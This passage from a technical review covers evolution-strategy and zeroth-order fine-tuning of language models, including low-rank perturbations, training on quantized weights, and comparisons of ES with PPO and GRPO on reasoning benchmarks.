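A real population also has sampling noise around that average. If the reward is linear over the distance of a perturbation, the expected squared error of an estimate from N antithetic pairs is κ/N times the squared length of the gradient, where

$$\kappa=mn+1+\frac{2(m+n+1)}{r}$$

Dense Gaussian noise gives mn + 1, so the last term is the extra error from using low-rank noise. For a 4096×4096 matrix at rank one, that term is 2 × 8,193 = 16,386, or 0.098% of the dense value of 16,777,217. The increase is small because the dense estimate is already extremely noisy, with a squared error nearly 17 million times the squared gradient for a single pair.

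Low-rank perturbations add proportionally more noise when the matrices are small. For the two 16×16 blocks that Kaya and Hashemi tested, the formula predicts 26% more noise, and they measured 26% in one block and 32% in the other. The extra noise can determine whether training works at all. On an 8×8 quadratic problem with 16 directions and a step size of 0.3, their formula predicts that the expected loss grows by about 5% per step at rank one and shrinks by 12% at rank eight, though the average update is exact in both cases.

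Language models consist mostly of wide matrices, for which a higher rank helped little. In six comparisons on Countdown and GSM8K, rank eight made each iteration 12% to 25% slower, and only one comparison showed a clear gain in reward (0.8 points). Rank eight improved next-token loss by 0.6% to 2.2% for the same number of evaluations, but at equal running time its loss was about 2% worse on the models with 4 and 8 billion weights.

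The noise scale σ matters far more than the rank. At rank one, raising σ from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the training reward of Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K from 0.96 to 0.28. It makes sense to leave the rank at one and tune σ instead.

### LOO-ROLL: one evaluation per direction

EGGROLL's released language-model code evaluates each direction twice, as an antithetic pair. LOO-ROLL, a modification by Kaya and Hashemi, evaluates each direction once and subtracts a leave-one-out baseline, which is the average score of the other population members. If four members score 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, the first member's baseline is 0.467 and its weight in the update is −0.267. The baseline doesn't depend on the first member's own noise, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged.

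That weight also equals the member's distance from the full population mean, −0.2, times N/(N−1), which is 4/3 here. LOO-ROLL then standardizes the scores as EGGROLL does, which should cancel that constant factor. In practice, LOO-ROLL is therefore almost the same as Qiu and colleagues' unpaired, z-scored update with low-rank noise.

Without pairs, the same number of evaluations covers twice as many directions. This roughly halves the squared error in the linear model, and the measured reduction in the two transformer blocks was 49% to 50%.

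Kaya and Hashemi then compared complete training runs in 14 combinations of model and task, with five seeds each. The models were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and SmolLM2-1.7B, and the tasks were Countdown, GSM8K, competition mathematics (tested on MATH-500) and next-token prediction. At equal running time, LOO-ROLL was significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of the 14 comparisons before correction for multiple comparisons and in nine after it, including all eight on mathematics. No comparison significantly favored EGGROLL.

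| Model and test | EGGROLL | LOO-ROLL, equal time | LOO-ROLL's lead at equal evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B, GSM8K | 18.5% | 22.7% | +0.2 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 38.1% | 63.0% | −4.8 points |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 65.9% | 80.0% | −1.1 points |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 71.2% | 79.1% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 44.7% | 52.8% | +0.6 points |

The last column comes from runs in which LOO-ROLL used twice as many directions as EGGROLL and made the same number of updates. Thirteen of those 14 comparisons showed no significant difference, so halving the error of each update did not by itself produce better models. This is probably because LOO-ROLL kept EGGROLL's step size instead of taking the larger steps that less noise permits.

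The gains at equal time come from making more updates. When training a 14-billion-weight model on MATH-500, LOO-ROLL made about 523 updates in 29 hours, while EGGROLL made 200. But EGGROLL could have made about twice as many updates by using half as many pairs. Because the two methods did about equally well with equal evaluations per update, this might have matched much of LOO-ROLL's gain. The 14 comparisons don't include such a run, so they can't separate the benefit of the new baseline from the benefit of smaller, more frequent updates.

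They do suggest that evaluating each direction a second time is seldom worth the extra computation on mathematics. With the same number of directions and updates, and half the evaluations, LOO-ROLL matched or beat EGGROLL's average score on every GSM8K and MATH-500 comparison. On Countdown, it scored about 4 points lower than EGGROLL with the two Qwen models. Ba and colleagues likewise found no benefit from antithetic pairs on GSM8K.

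Kaya and Hashemi also tried to cancel the error caused by low rank by combining estimates at two ranks. With the same number of evaluations, this increased the squared error by a factor of 2.4 to 8.7, because combining the estimates amplifies sampling noise. A reference-point correction like MeZO-SVRG's did no better than plain EGGROLL in four comparisons.

### LOZO and SubZero: low rank with a single direction

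MeZO-type methods perturb the model in one direction per step and use that direction for the whole batch, so they don't have the memory-traffic problem that EGGROLL addresses. In *Enhancing Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning for Language Models with Low-Rank Structures*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead used low-rank noise to match the structure of the gradient. When they fine-tuned OPT-1.3B on COPA, the gradient of a 2048×2048 matrix was close to low rank, with most of its magnitude in a few directions. MeZO's estimate is a slope times a dense random matrix, which almost always has full rank.

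LOZO perturbs each matrix by σUVᵀ and −σUVᵀ, where U and V are thin random matrices, and multiplies the measured slope by UVᵀ/r. It omits EGGROLL's factor of 1/√r from the perturbation, so the same σ changes the weights √r times as much.

Matching the gradient's rank doesn't make an estimate more accurate, because random U and V are unrelated to the directions in which the gradient is large. If LOZO drew new U and V at every step, its estimate for small σ would be the same as EGGROLL's from one antithetic pair. By Kaya and Hashemi's formula, that estimate is slightly noisier than MeZO's.

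LOZO instead draws a new U at every step but keeps V for several steps, which Chen and colleagues call lazy sampling. Each update in that period is a multiple of UVᵀ with the same V, so the sum of the updates also has rank at most r. Chen and colleagues argue that changing V at every step would leave too little time to explore each subspace and change the model too abruptly.

Lazy sampling also reduces the memory needed for momentum. A running average of updates that share V can be stored as an m×r matrix. For a 4096×4096 weight matrix at rank 2, that means storing 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

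But keeping a random V doesn't, on average, make each forward pass more informative. As with a random mask in Sparse MeZO, the squared gradient and the number of dimensions to search shrink by the same factor, here to about r/n of their full values. Chen and colleagues report that LOZO beat MeZO on most tasks, with models from 350 million to 66 billion weights. Something else has to explain these gains, possibly lower curvature in the chosen subspaces or better-tuned settings.

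SubZero, from Yu and colleagues, also projects the perturbations into a low-rank subspace, and Sarkar and colleagues say this improves convergence. The same arithmetic applies to any random subspace. If each perturbation of an m×n weight matrix is a random r×r core between two fixed thin matrices, the search covers r² dimensions and keeps about r²/(mn) of the squared gradient. To keep more, a method has to use some knowledge of the task to choose its subspace.

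### ESSA and AdaZeta: searching a few adapter parameters

ESSA, which Korotyshova and colleagues introduced in 2025, gets that knowledge from supervised training. As Sarkar and colleagues describe it, ESSA first trains LoRA adapters on worked examples, then uses singular value decomposition to split each adapter into a set of directions and a strength for each one. CMA-ES then searches for better strengths while the directions stay fixed.

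A rank-16 adapter for a 4096×4096 matrix contains 131,072 numbers but has only 16 nonzero singular values. If CMA-ES optimized only the singular values of 200 such adapters, it would have 3,200 numbers to optimize, and its covariance matrix would have about 10 million entries, which easily fits in memory. According to Sarkar and colleagues, ESSA performed about as well as GRPO on mathematics in much less running time. The supervised stage presumably needs backpropagation, so ESSA would avoid it only in the reward stage.

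AdaZeta keeps the search space small for supervised tasks by perturbing only components added to a frozen model, but in Liu and colleagues' comparison it did no better than plain MeZO applied to a LoRA adapter.

The table compares these approaches for a single 4096×4096 matrix.

| Search | Random numbers per direction | What the whole run can change |
|---|---|---|
| Dense ES | 16.8 million | anything |
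| EGGROLL or LOO-ROLL, rank 1 | 8,192 | anything, given enough members or updates |
| LOZO, rank 2 | 8,192, plus 8,192 for each new V | anything over many periods, but at most rank 2 within each |
| ESSA, rank 16 | 16 | the strengths of 16 fixed directions |

### What each kind of search can miss

A search confined to a fixed subspace can't reach any solution outside it. Suppose a search may change only the diagonal entries of a 2×2 matrix, but the reward depends only on the upper right entry. Every member of the population then gets the same score, and neither a larger one nor a longer run will help. ESSA can strengthen, weaken or reverse what the supervised adapters learned, but it can't add a direction that they lack. The quality of the subspace therefore matters a great deal. Hyper-ES, for example, did much worse with random directions than with learned ones.

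Low-rank noise on all the weights can reach any direction over time, because each population member uses newly sampled factors. But most of each perturbation falls on directions that don't affect the reward. If a good subspace is known, searching only within it avoids most of that noise.

An individual low-rank perturbation can also miss rewards that require several independent changes at once. For example, a change to a 2×2 matrix might earn a reward only if its upper left entry and its determinant are both positive. A quarter of dense Gaussian perturbations succeed, and their average points toward more successes. A rank-one matrix always has a determinant of zero, so a rank-one population never succeeds and the update gets no signal. This reward is far from the quadratic case, in which rank-one noise is exact on average. It is unknown how often language-model tasks resemble this example,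 but if a rank-one population gets no signal, a few trial updates can test whether a higher rank helps, using little compute.

A similar test works when a subspace search has stopped improving. Training can continue from the same model with rank-one noise on all the weights. If the reward starts to rise again, the subspace was probably limiting the search.

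## Training on inference hardware and quantized weights

Many people run language models in quantized form, which stores each weight as a small integer to save memory. Forward-only methods seem well suited to training these models because they need little beyond the forward pass that the hardware already runs. They can fine-tune a model with 7 billion weights in about 5 GB of memory. But the integers are too coarse to record the small changes that training makes, so the methods below use various workarounds. Backpropagation through a small adapter needs more memory than forward-only methods, but it did much better in a direct comparison.

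### One weight on an 8-bit grid

Quantization divides a group of weights by a shared scale Δ and rounds each result to an integer q, so the model computes with the approximation Δq in place of each original weight w. In a common 8-bit scheme, the integers run from −127 to 127. If the largest weight in the group is 0.127, then Δ is 0.001, and a weight of 0.0234 becomes the integer 23, which stands for 0.023.

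A typical ES update at Qiu and colleagues' settings changes a weight by 0.00009, or 0.09 of a grid step, so a weight stored as 23 moves to 23.09 and rounds back to 23. Five hundred such updates in the same direction should raise the weight by 45 steps, but rounding after each one leaves it at 23. A 4-bit grid with integers from −7 to 7 has a Δ of 0.018 for the same group, so even a perturbation of 0.001 covers only about an eighteenth of a step. Rounding to the nearest integer then erases the perturbations too, and every member of the population is the same model.

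Backpropagation can't train the integers directly either. The loss stays constant as the unrounded weight moves between two rounding thresholds, so its derivative there is zero. The usual workaround, the straight-through estimator, treats rounding as if it had a slope of 1. *QuZO* argues that this approximation gets worse as the number of bits falls.

Backpropagation still works through a quantized model. QLoRA freezes the 4-bit weights and trains a 16-bit LoRA adapter beside them, so the values it updates are never rounded to the quantization grid. The statement by Xu, Miikkulainen and Qiu (2026) in *Quantized Evolution Strategies* that standard fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning, cannot be used on quantized models is therefore true only of the integer weights, not of an adapter. *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists QLoRA among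 the options for reinforcement learning.

### Perturbing the scales

Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Quantized Neural Networks with Zeroth-order Optimization*, avoid the grid by keeping the integers fixed. Their method, QZO, runs the MeZO loop on the scales, which are continuous. If a group has scale Δ = 0.001 and integers 23, −40 and 0, its weights are 0.023, −0.040 and 0. Raising Δ to 0.0011 changes them to 0.0253, −0.044 and 0. All the weights in a group therefore change by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same and a weight of zero stays at zero.

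With one scale for every 128 weights, OPT-6.7B has about 50 million scales to train instead of 6.65 billion weights. Regenerating the noise also takes much less computation. MeZO generates its random direction four times per step, which takes about 27 billion random numbers on this model, while QZO needs about 200 million.

QZO also clips the measured slope to between −100 and 100 before each update, because training often collapsed without a limit. On SST-2, Llama-2-7B learned too little with limits of 50 or less and became unstable above 150. Clipping shortens the longest estimates, so Shang and colleagues' proof that it leaves the average estimate equal to the gradient can't be right. With Gaussian directions and a small σ, the average estimate for one batch keeps the gradient's direction, but its length shrinks in proportion to the share of slopes that exceed the limit.

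The table gives averages over five tasks (SST-2, RTE, CB, BoolQ and SQuAD).

| Model | Untrained, 4-bit | QZO, 4-bit | MeZO, 16-bit | Backpropagation, 16-bit | Memory, QZO and MeZO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 52.1 | 72.4 | 74.4 | 79.1 | 4.8 and 14.8 GB |
| Llama-2-7B | 53.2 | 74.5 | 72.0 | 75.1 | 5.0 and 14.8 GB |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 79.2 | 84.8 | 79.2 | 6.3 and 20.5 GB |

QZO roughly matches MeZO on two of the three models while using a third of the memory. The backpropagation runs used plain SGD to save compute and did worse than MeZO on Llama-3.1-8B, so they are a weak upper limit on performance. The memory figures are for a batch size of 1, whereas training used batches of 16.

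Shang and colleagues also trained Llama-2-13B at 2 bits per weight, using 5.78 GB of memory. This run updated the unquantized parts of the model as well as the scales. Accuracy rose from 57.6% to 80.5% on SST-2, but only by about a point each on RTE and BoolQ.

They report that QZO needs about 1% of the computation of MeZO because it trains so few parameters. This can't be right either, because both methods run the whole model twice per step. They list 82 trillion operations for the entire OPT-6.7B run, but the 40,000 forward passes in that run would take over 500 trillion even if each one read a single token. Their count probably leaves out the multiplications that involve quantized weights.

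### Rounding at random

QuZO changes the integers themselves and uses stochastic rounding so that small changes aren't always rounded to zero. A value of 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.3. The update of 0.09 steps from the earlier example moves the weight by a whole step about once in 11 updates. After 100 such updates, the weight has moved 9 steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.

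The perturbation needs more care because a zeroth-order estimate uses it twice, to measure the slope and to set the direction of the update. For a value of 0.3, the product of the two uses should average 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If both uses share the same rounded value, the product is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.3. QuZO therefore rounds the noise twice with independent random draws. It measures the slope with one rounded copy and updates along the other, so the product averages 0.09.

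In the QuZO experiments that trained OPT-1.3B on DROP at 4 bits, the version with a single rounding failed to converge, while the version with two roundings reached about the same loss as 8-bit training. A smaller step size might also have helped the single-rounding version, because a single rounding enlarges every entry of the average estimate by the same factor if all weights share the same noise and rounding. One drawback of independent roundings is that a QuZO step, unlike a small MeZO step, can raise the loss on its own batch, because the update no longer follows the direction in which the program measured the slope.

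On LLaMA-2-7B with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, QuZO reached an F1 score of 68.1 on SQuAD. Backpropagation with the straight-through estimator reached 30.0 at the same precision and 90.7 at full precision. 4-bit training on MultiRC used 4.5 GB of memory with QuZO and 6.3 GB with backpropagation.

The simplest way to avoid rounding is to train only a high-precision adapter, which forward-only methods can also do. The QuZO paper's comparison includes MeZO with a 32-bit LoRA adapter on quantized models. On a 4-bit OPT-1.3B, MeZO averaged 61.1 over five tasks, and QuZO with a quantized adapter averaged 60.6. On an 8-bit LLaMA-2-7B, MeZO averaged 71.3 and QuZO 69.4. QuZO beat MeZO on LLaMA-2-13B, but that MeZO run was probably poorly tuned, since its F1 score on SQuAD was only 63.7, compared with 87.0 on the 7B model. Quantized training therefore matters mainly when the hardware can't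 run a high-precision adapter.

### Carrying the rounding error forward

Stochastic rounding adds noise to every update. QES, the method of Xu and colleagues, instead rounds to the nearest integer and saves what rounding removed. It still uses stochastic rounding to create its perturbations. If g is the ES update direction in grid steps, each iteration computes

$$u_t=\alpha g_t+\gamma e_{t-1},\qquad \Delta q_t=\mathrm{round}(u_t),\qquad e_t=u_t-\Delta q_t$$

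where e is the saved error and γ is a decay factor of at most 1. With γ = 1 and a steady update of 0.09 steps, the saved error grows until the sixth update brings the total to 0.54. The integer then moves up by 1, and an error of −0.46 carries over. From then on, the weight moves about once every 11 updates, which is the intended speed.

Xu and colleagues suggest γ = 0.9, which lets old errors fade but means that very small updates are still lost. A steady update of size a builds up to at most a/(1−γ), or 10a, so an update below 0.05 steps never reaches the rounding threshold of 0.5. Without the saved error, any update below 0.5 steps is lost.

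A 16-bit error for every weight takes up four times as much memory as 4-bit weights do. QES avoids storing it by keeping the noise seeds and rewards of about the last 50 iterations. Before each update it does the following:

1. It sets the error to zero and goes back to the oldest iteration in the record.
2. It regenerates that iteration's perturbations from their seeds and combines them with the recorded rewards.
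3. It adds the decayed error, rounds, and keeps the new error.
4. It repeats this for each later iteration up to the present, then computes the new update.

Starting the replay from zero does little harm, because an error from 50 iterations ago has shrunk to 0.5% of its original size. The replay makes a further approximation by using the current weights instead of the past ones to check that no weight leaves the grid.

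The replay takes time because, with a population of 30, it regenerates 1,500 full-length directions for every update. Cai and colleagues' timings for AdaMeZO imply about 0.02 seconds per direction on a model with 1.3 billion weights. At that rate, the replay would add roughly 30 seconds per update, or 2.5 hours over the 300 iterations that Xu and colleagues ran. Storing the error instead would take 2.6 GB for that model, which is probably the better choice when there is memory to spare.

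Xu and colleagues report these accuracies on Countdown. W8A8 means 8-bit weights and activations.

| Model | Format | Untrained | QuZO | QES with stored error | QES with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4-bit | 3.5 | 5.3 | 18.1 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8-bit | 4.2 | 4.5 | 22.1 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | W8A8 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 15.3 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4-bit | 2.8 | 14.3 | 33.5 | 31.9 |
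| Qwen2.5-3B | 8-bit | 4.5 | 15.9 | 33.3 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | W8A8 | 8.2 | 10.8 | 31.7 | 21.4 |

QES beats QuZO in every row. The replay version, which only approximates the stored error, scores 4 points higher than the version that stores it in both 8-bit rows and 10 points lower in the last row. Such large differences between nearly identical methods suggest that single runs vary a lot, so the table supports QES's large lead over QuZO but not the ranking of formats.

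### The forward-only methods against QLoRA

In *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space*, Wu, Lin and Yao (2026) compared all three methods with QLoRA on small models, with three runs each. They used GSM8K and MASSIVE, where the model turns a spoken-style command into a structured description that must be correct in every part.

| Method | GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B | MASSIVE, Qwen3-0.6B | MASSIVE, Llama-3.2-1B |
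|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 16-bit | 37.5 | 36.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Untrained, 4-bit | 27.1 | 25.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| QuZO | 29.5 | 26.5 | 31.3 | 46.4 |
| QZO | 29.8 | 27.6 | 30.1 | 45.2 |
| QES | 28.8 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 43.6 |
| QLoRA, adapter kept | 39.6 | 38.2 | 57.2 | 63.4 |
| QLoRA, merged and rounded to 4 bits | 26.5 | 24.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GradCodeS | 45.7 | 40.5 | 65.9 | 67.4 |

On GSM8K, the forward-only methods recovered at most a quarter of the accuracy lost to quantization. They improved the models much more on MASSIVE, where the untrained models probably failed because their answers weren't in the required format. MeZO showed a similar pattern on 16-bit models.

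QLoRA did far better on both tasks, but only when its adapter was kept separate. Merging the adapter into the weights and rounding the result to 4 bits returned accuracy to about the untrained level, presumably because most of the changes were smaller than half a grid step. Merging is seldom necessary, though, and keeping the adapter separate increases storage by only 2%, from 4 bits per weight to an average of 4.08.

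GradCodeS, Wu and colleagues' own method, uses one backward pass to estimate which integers to change, samples several nearby settings, and keeps the one with the lowest loss on the batch. Its results show that a fully 4-bit model can learn these tasks, so the grid alone doesn't explain the weak results of the forward-only methods. As the developers of a rival method, Wu and colleagues had less reason to tune the others carefully. They also trained on worked solutions, while Xu and colleagues designed QES for rewards, so the comparison doesn't contradict the Countdown results.

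### Pretraining a model made only of integers

Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a language model from scratch in 8-bit integers. The model, EGG, is a recurrent network with 6 layers, a width of 256, and no activation functions. Its nonlinearity comes from clipping sums to the 8-bit range, so 100 plus 50 gives 127.

EGG learned to predict text one character at a time on MiniPile, a small general text collection. Each population member read 100 tokens between updates and carried its hidden state forward until the document ended. The batch stayed at 16 sequences while the population ranged from 2 to 1,048,576, so in the largest run at least 65,536 members shared each sequence. That run fit on a single GPU and reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte. A 32-bit transformer with the same number of layers and width reached 3.58 with backpropagation and the same batch size. A population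 of 2, which is comparable to MeZO, did much worse.

The result shows that ES can train an integer network that backpropagation can't handle directly, but not that ES is an efficient way to pretrain. The largest run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer, which trained with plain SGD instead of the usual Adam. Both models are also poor at the task, since a loss of 3.40 bits leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among 10 or 11 equally likely characters. A transformer of this shape has about 5 million weights, excluding embeddings, so a 7-billion-weight model is over a thousand times larger. It is unknown whether larger models need larger populations. If they do, the compute required would quickly become prohibitive.

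Sarkar and colleagues also started from a pretrained model, converting the 7-billion-weight RWKV-7 to 8-bit integers. The quantized model initially solved no GSM8K problems. They then used EGGROLL to train it to match the original model's token probabilities on worked solutions, and it gradually became able to solve some of the problems again. This training restored an ability lost to quantization, which is easier than teaching the model a new one.

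### What the runtime has to allow

Cognizant AI Lab's *Quantized Evolution Strategies* (2026), a summary of QES for general readers, claims that any system able to run a quantized model can also fine-tune it. As a statement about memory, this is nearly right. But the software that runs the model, called the runtime, also has to support several operations that ordinary inference doesn't need:

- **Changing the weights between passes.** Software for phones and neural processing units (chips built to run neural networks) often compiles the weights into a fixed format. Recompiling twice per step would be far too slow. QZO needs to change only the scales, and an adapter that the runtime accepts as an input avoids the problem altogether.
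- **Returning a precise loss.** A MeZO-type method needs the probability of each correct token, and a runtime that returns only generated text can't supply it. ES on an outcome reward can work with the text alone.
- **Regenerating the noise near the weights.** Sending billions of random numbers from the main processor to the accelerator would be slow.
- **Clearing its caches.** Inference servers often keep intermediate results for prompts they have seen before. After a perturbation, those results belong to a different model.

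An inference server that can load many LoRA adapters already meets most of these requirements, because it can run each population member as an adapter, as in EGGROLL, without changing the quantized weights.

The speed of these methods on small devices is less certain than their memory use. QuZO's experiments ran on A100 data-center GPUs, and its developers acknowledge that they have not yet built a training system with low-precision arithmetic, so its promised savings in time and energy on embedded hardware are projections. Shang and colleagues used a consumer graphics card, the RTX 4090, which is much faster than a phone. At their settings, a run processes 640,000 texts. If the texts average 50 tokens and a device processes 500 tokens per second, the run would take about 18 hours, not counting the time to generate noise. Training on rewards would be even slower, because the device would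 have to generate answers one token at a time.

### When an adapter with backpropagation fits the same device

Forward-only training is necessary when the chip or its software can't run a backward pass, or when loading the model leaves almost no free memory on the device. A non-differentiable reward doesn't make it necessary, because policy-gradient methods can train an adapter with such a reward.

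On an ordinary GPU, memory usually determines whether a model can be trained with backpropagation or only with forward passes. For a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B, Panchal and colleagues measured 12 GB with checkpointed backpropagation and 6 GB with forward passes alone. On similar texts, an 8 GB card can therefore train that model only with forward passes, while a 16 GB card has room for checkpointed backpropagation. The 24 GB card that Shang and colleagues used would have had room for QLoRA on all three of their 4-bit models. QuZO's developers report a larger gap on OPT-1.3B, where QLoRA used 5.5 times as much memory as their method, but such ratios depend heavily on batch size, text length and checkpointing.

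Even on the 8 GB card, a smaller model with QLoRA is worth trying first. It should finish much sooner, and the larger model may lose its advantage because forward-only training is weaker. Forward-only training makes more sense if the larger model can already do most of the task and only has to learn a format or a preference.

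## Comparing accuracy and cost with PPO and GRPO

ES can match or beat PPO and GRPO on reasoning tasks. How much ES and GRPO differ, and sometimes which does better, depends on how carefully the researchers set up GRPO and how many answers each method generates. ES's largest early leads came partly from a weak GRPO baseline. In the most direct test with equal computation, GRPO was more likely to answer correctly on the first attempt, while ES was more likely to find at least one correct answer in many attempts.

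### The Countdown scores and their changing baselines

Qiu and colleagues trained seven models on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Their September 2025 paper compared ES with one implementation each of PPO and GRPO. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, GRPO scored 0.3% with 8 answers per question and 0.5% with 30, while ES scored 14.4%. The February 2026 version added runs using VERL, an open-source reinforcement learning library, in which GRPO scored 13.0% and Dr. GRPO scored 13.5% on the same model. Nearly all of the original gap between ES and GRPO on that model therefore came from the GRPO implementation.

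The table gives accuracy on 2,000 test questions. The third column shows the best of the three original PPO and GRPO runs.

| Model | Untrained | Best original baseline | GRPO, VERL | Dr. GRPO, VERL | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
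| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

ES still has the highest score in every row, but the new baselines cut its average lead over the best competitor from 14.4 points to 7.0. With 2,000 questions, the difference between two scores near 14% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the 0.9-point lead on Qwen2.5-0.5B is effectively a tie. The 16.7-point lead on Qwen2.5-3B is far too large to come from the choice of test questions.

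The abstract of the first version also claimed that ES was more sample-efficient than reinforcement learning, but the 2026 abstract does not. All the runs generated the same number of answers, about 3 million (15,000 per training question) if every ES member answered all 200 training questions. GRPO may have stopped improving long before the end. The comparison therefore shows which method is ahead after a very long run, not which one learns from fewer answers.

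ES also raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 0.2% to 29.5% on ARC-AGI and Qwen2.5-3B's from 2.5% to 69.5% on small Sudoku puzzles. Qiu and colleagues didn't run PPO or GRPO on either task. For ARC-AGI, they cite an earlier report in which GRPO brought little improvement.

### Two independent tests

Two other groups compared ES with GRPO, again using 200 training questions per task, and got opposite results. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons:

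| Task | Qwen2.5-1.5B, ES | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | Llama-3.2-1B, ES | Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 53.0 | 56.4 | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| GSM8K | 77.4 | 80.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH | 59.1 | 63.2 | 32.2 | 35.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.2 | 18.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 |

Most of the gaps are 3 to 4 points. The exception is Countdown on Llama-3.2-1B, where GRPO scored more than twice as high as ES.

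Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks and found ES ahead on three after 100 iterations and on all four after 300.

| Training | Countdown | MATH | Chemistry questions | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 61.8 | 63.4 | 83.7 |
| GRPO | 74.5 | 68.8 | 74.9 | 86.6 |
| ES, 100 iterations | 75.1 | 72.4 | 68.1 | 87.2 |
| ES, 300 iterations | 78.6 | 74.0 | 76.5 | 88.1 |

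Some of these leads are no larger than the measurement error. In a related experiment with three run seeds, Hoy and colleagues report the same untrained model's average score on MATH as 61.4% alongside the ES runs and 66.2% alongside the GRPO runs. This 4.8-point difference must come from the evaluation, and it is nearly as large as ES's 5.2-point lead on MATH after 300 iterations. The Countdown result is firmer. Averaged over the same three seeds, ES reached 74.5% after 100 iterations and GRPO 69.2%, a 5.3-point lead, compared with a 3.6-point gap in ES's favor between the untrained scores. A single-seed repeat on Llama-3.2-3B gave almost equal Countdown scores, 37.4% for ES and 37.8% for GRPO.

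### Why the results disagree

The Countdown scores on Llama-3.2-1B show most clearly that the two groups' results differ on GRPO. Qiu and colleagues got 14.9% with GRPO, while Abdi and colleagues got 37.6%. Their ES scores were close, at 16.8% and 15.2% respectively. Both groups used VERL with a KL coefficient of 0.001, so the library alone can't explain the GRPO difference.

In their GRPO runs, Abdi and colleagues also sampled 30 answers per question, compared with 8 for Qiu and colleagues, and divided each batch of 200 questions into mini-batches of 32, which allows several updates per batch. They reported each run's highest validation accuracy, while Qiu and colleagues stopped every run after a fixed number of answers. If a GRPO run peaks and then declines, the decline can greatly lower its score under Qiu and colleagues' rule but doesn't affect the highest accuracy. Reporting the highest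 accuracy also raises the scores of both methods slightly, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, ES itself improved from 37.3% to 53.0%. Abdi and colleagues changed the weights from bf16 to fp16 and put the questions in the chat format that Qwen models expect. They report that each change helped on some tasks. The gain from fp16 fits the earlier calculation that bf16 rounding can erase much of an ES update.

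Better tuning could shift the comparison in favor of either ES or the RL baselines. Abdi and colleagues used one group of settings per method, with σ = 0.001 for ES. Hoy and colleagues tried three values of σ and chose 0.0015, so Abdi's ES runs may have been undertuned. For GRPO on Qwen3-4B, Hoy and colleagues tried four learning rates and chose 10⁻⁵. Qiu and colleagues ran their VERL baselines at the library's standard rate of 10⁻⁶, and their published parameter sweep covers only the older baselines. The best rate for Qwen3-4B may not suit other models, but the tenfold difference is large enough to justify testing a higher rate in the VERL baselines.

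The result also depends on how many iterations ES runs. On the chemistry questions, ES was 6.8 points behind GRPO after 100 iterations and 1.6 points ahead after 300. The GRPO runs ended after 80 steps, on a schedule that gradually lowered the learning rate, so the comparison doesn't show how a longer GRPO run would have scored.

All three groups also used unusually small training sets. A set of 200 questions suits ES because every member of the population can answer all of them in every iteration. Ba and colleagues instead made two passes through the GSM8K training set, giving ES and GRPO the same amount of computation. GRPO scored higher than ES on the GSM8K test with all three models (78.1% to 73.2% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 84.7% to 81.6% on Llama-3.2-3B, and 92.3% to 91.0% on Qwen2.5-7B). On the 7B model, ES finished slightly below the untrained score of 91.8%.

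### Harder mathematics and the newer variants

For harder mathematics, Qiu and colleagues compared ES with three models that other groups had already trained and released: SimpleRL-Zero (trained with GRPO), Oat-Zero (Dr. GRPO) and OpenReasoner-Zero (PPO). They used ES to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems from the MATH dataset, with answers of up to 3,000 tokens and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. On five benchmarks, including MATH-500 and the AIME 2024 competition, ES improved the base model substantially and was competitive with all three released models.

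The three baselines are strong because their developers had tuned them for mathematics, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. OpenReasoner-Zero was trained on a different dataset, and Qiu and colleagues describe the baselines only as Qwen2.5 models, so some may have started from a different base model than the ES runs. Qiu and colleagues also chose a prompt template that worked well for ES, and the template affects scores.

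They also used the test benchmarks to choose which ES checkpoints to report. The checkpoint from step 336 had a high average across the benchmarks, and the one from step 192 had the best MATH-500 score. The third came from step 160 plus ten further updates with a smaller step size. Choosing checkpoints this way inflates their scores, especially on a benchmark as small as AIME, where each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. Qiu and colleagues note that the practice is common in this literature, so the competing methods' scores may be inflated too.

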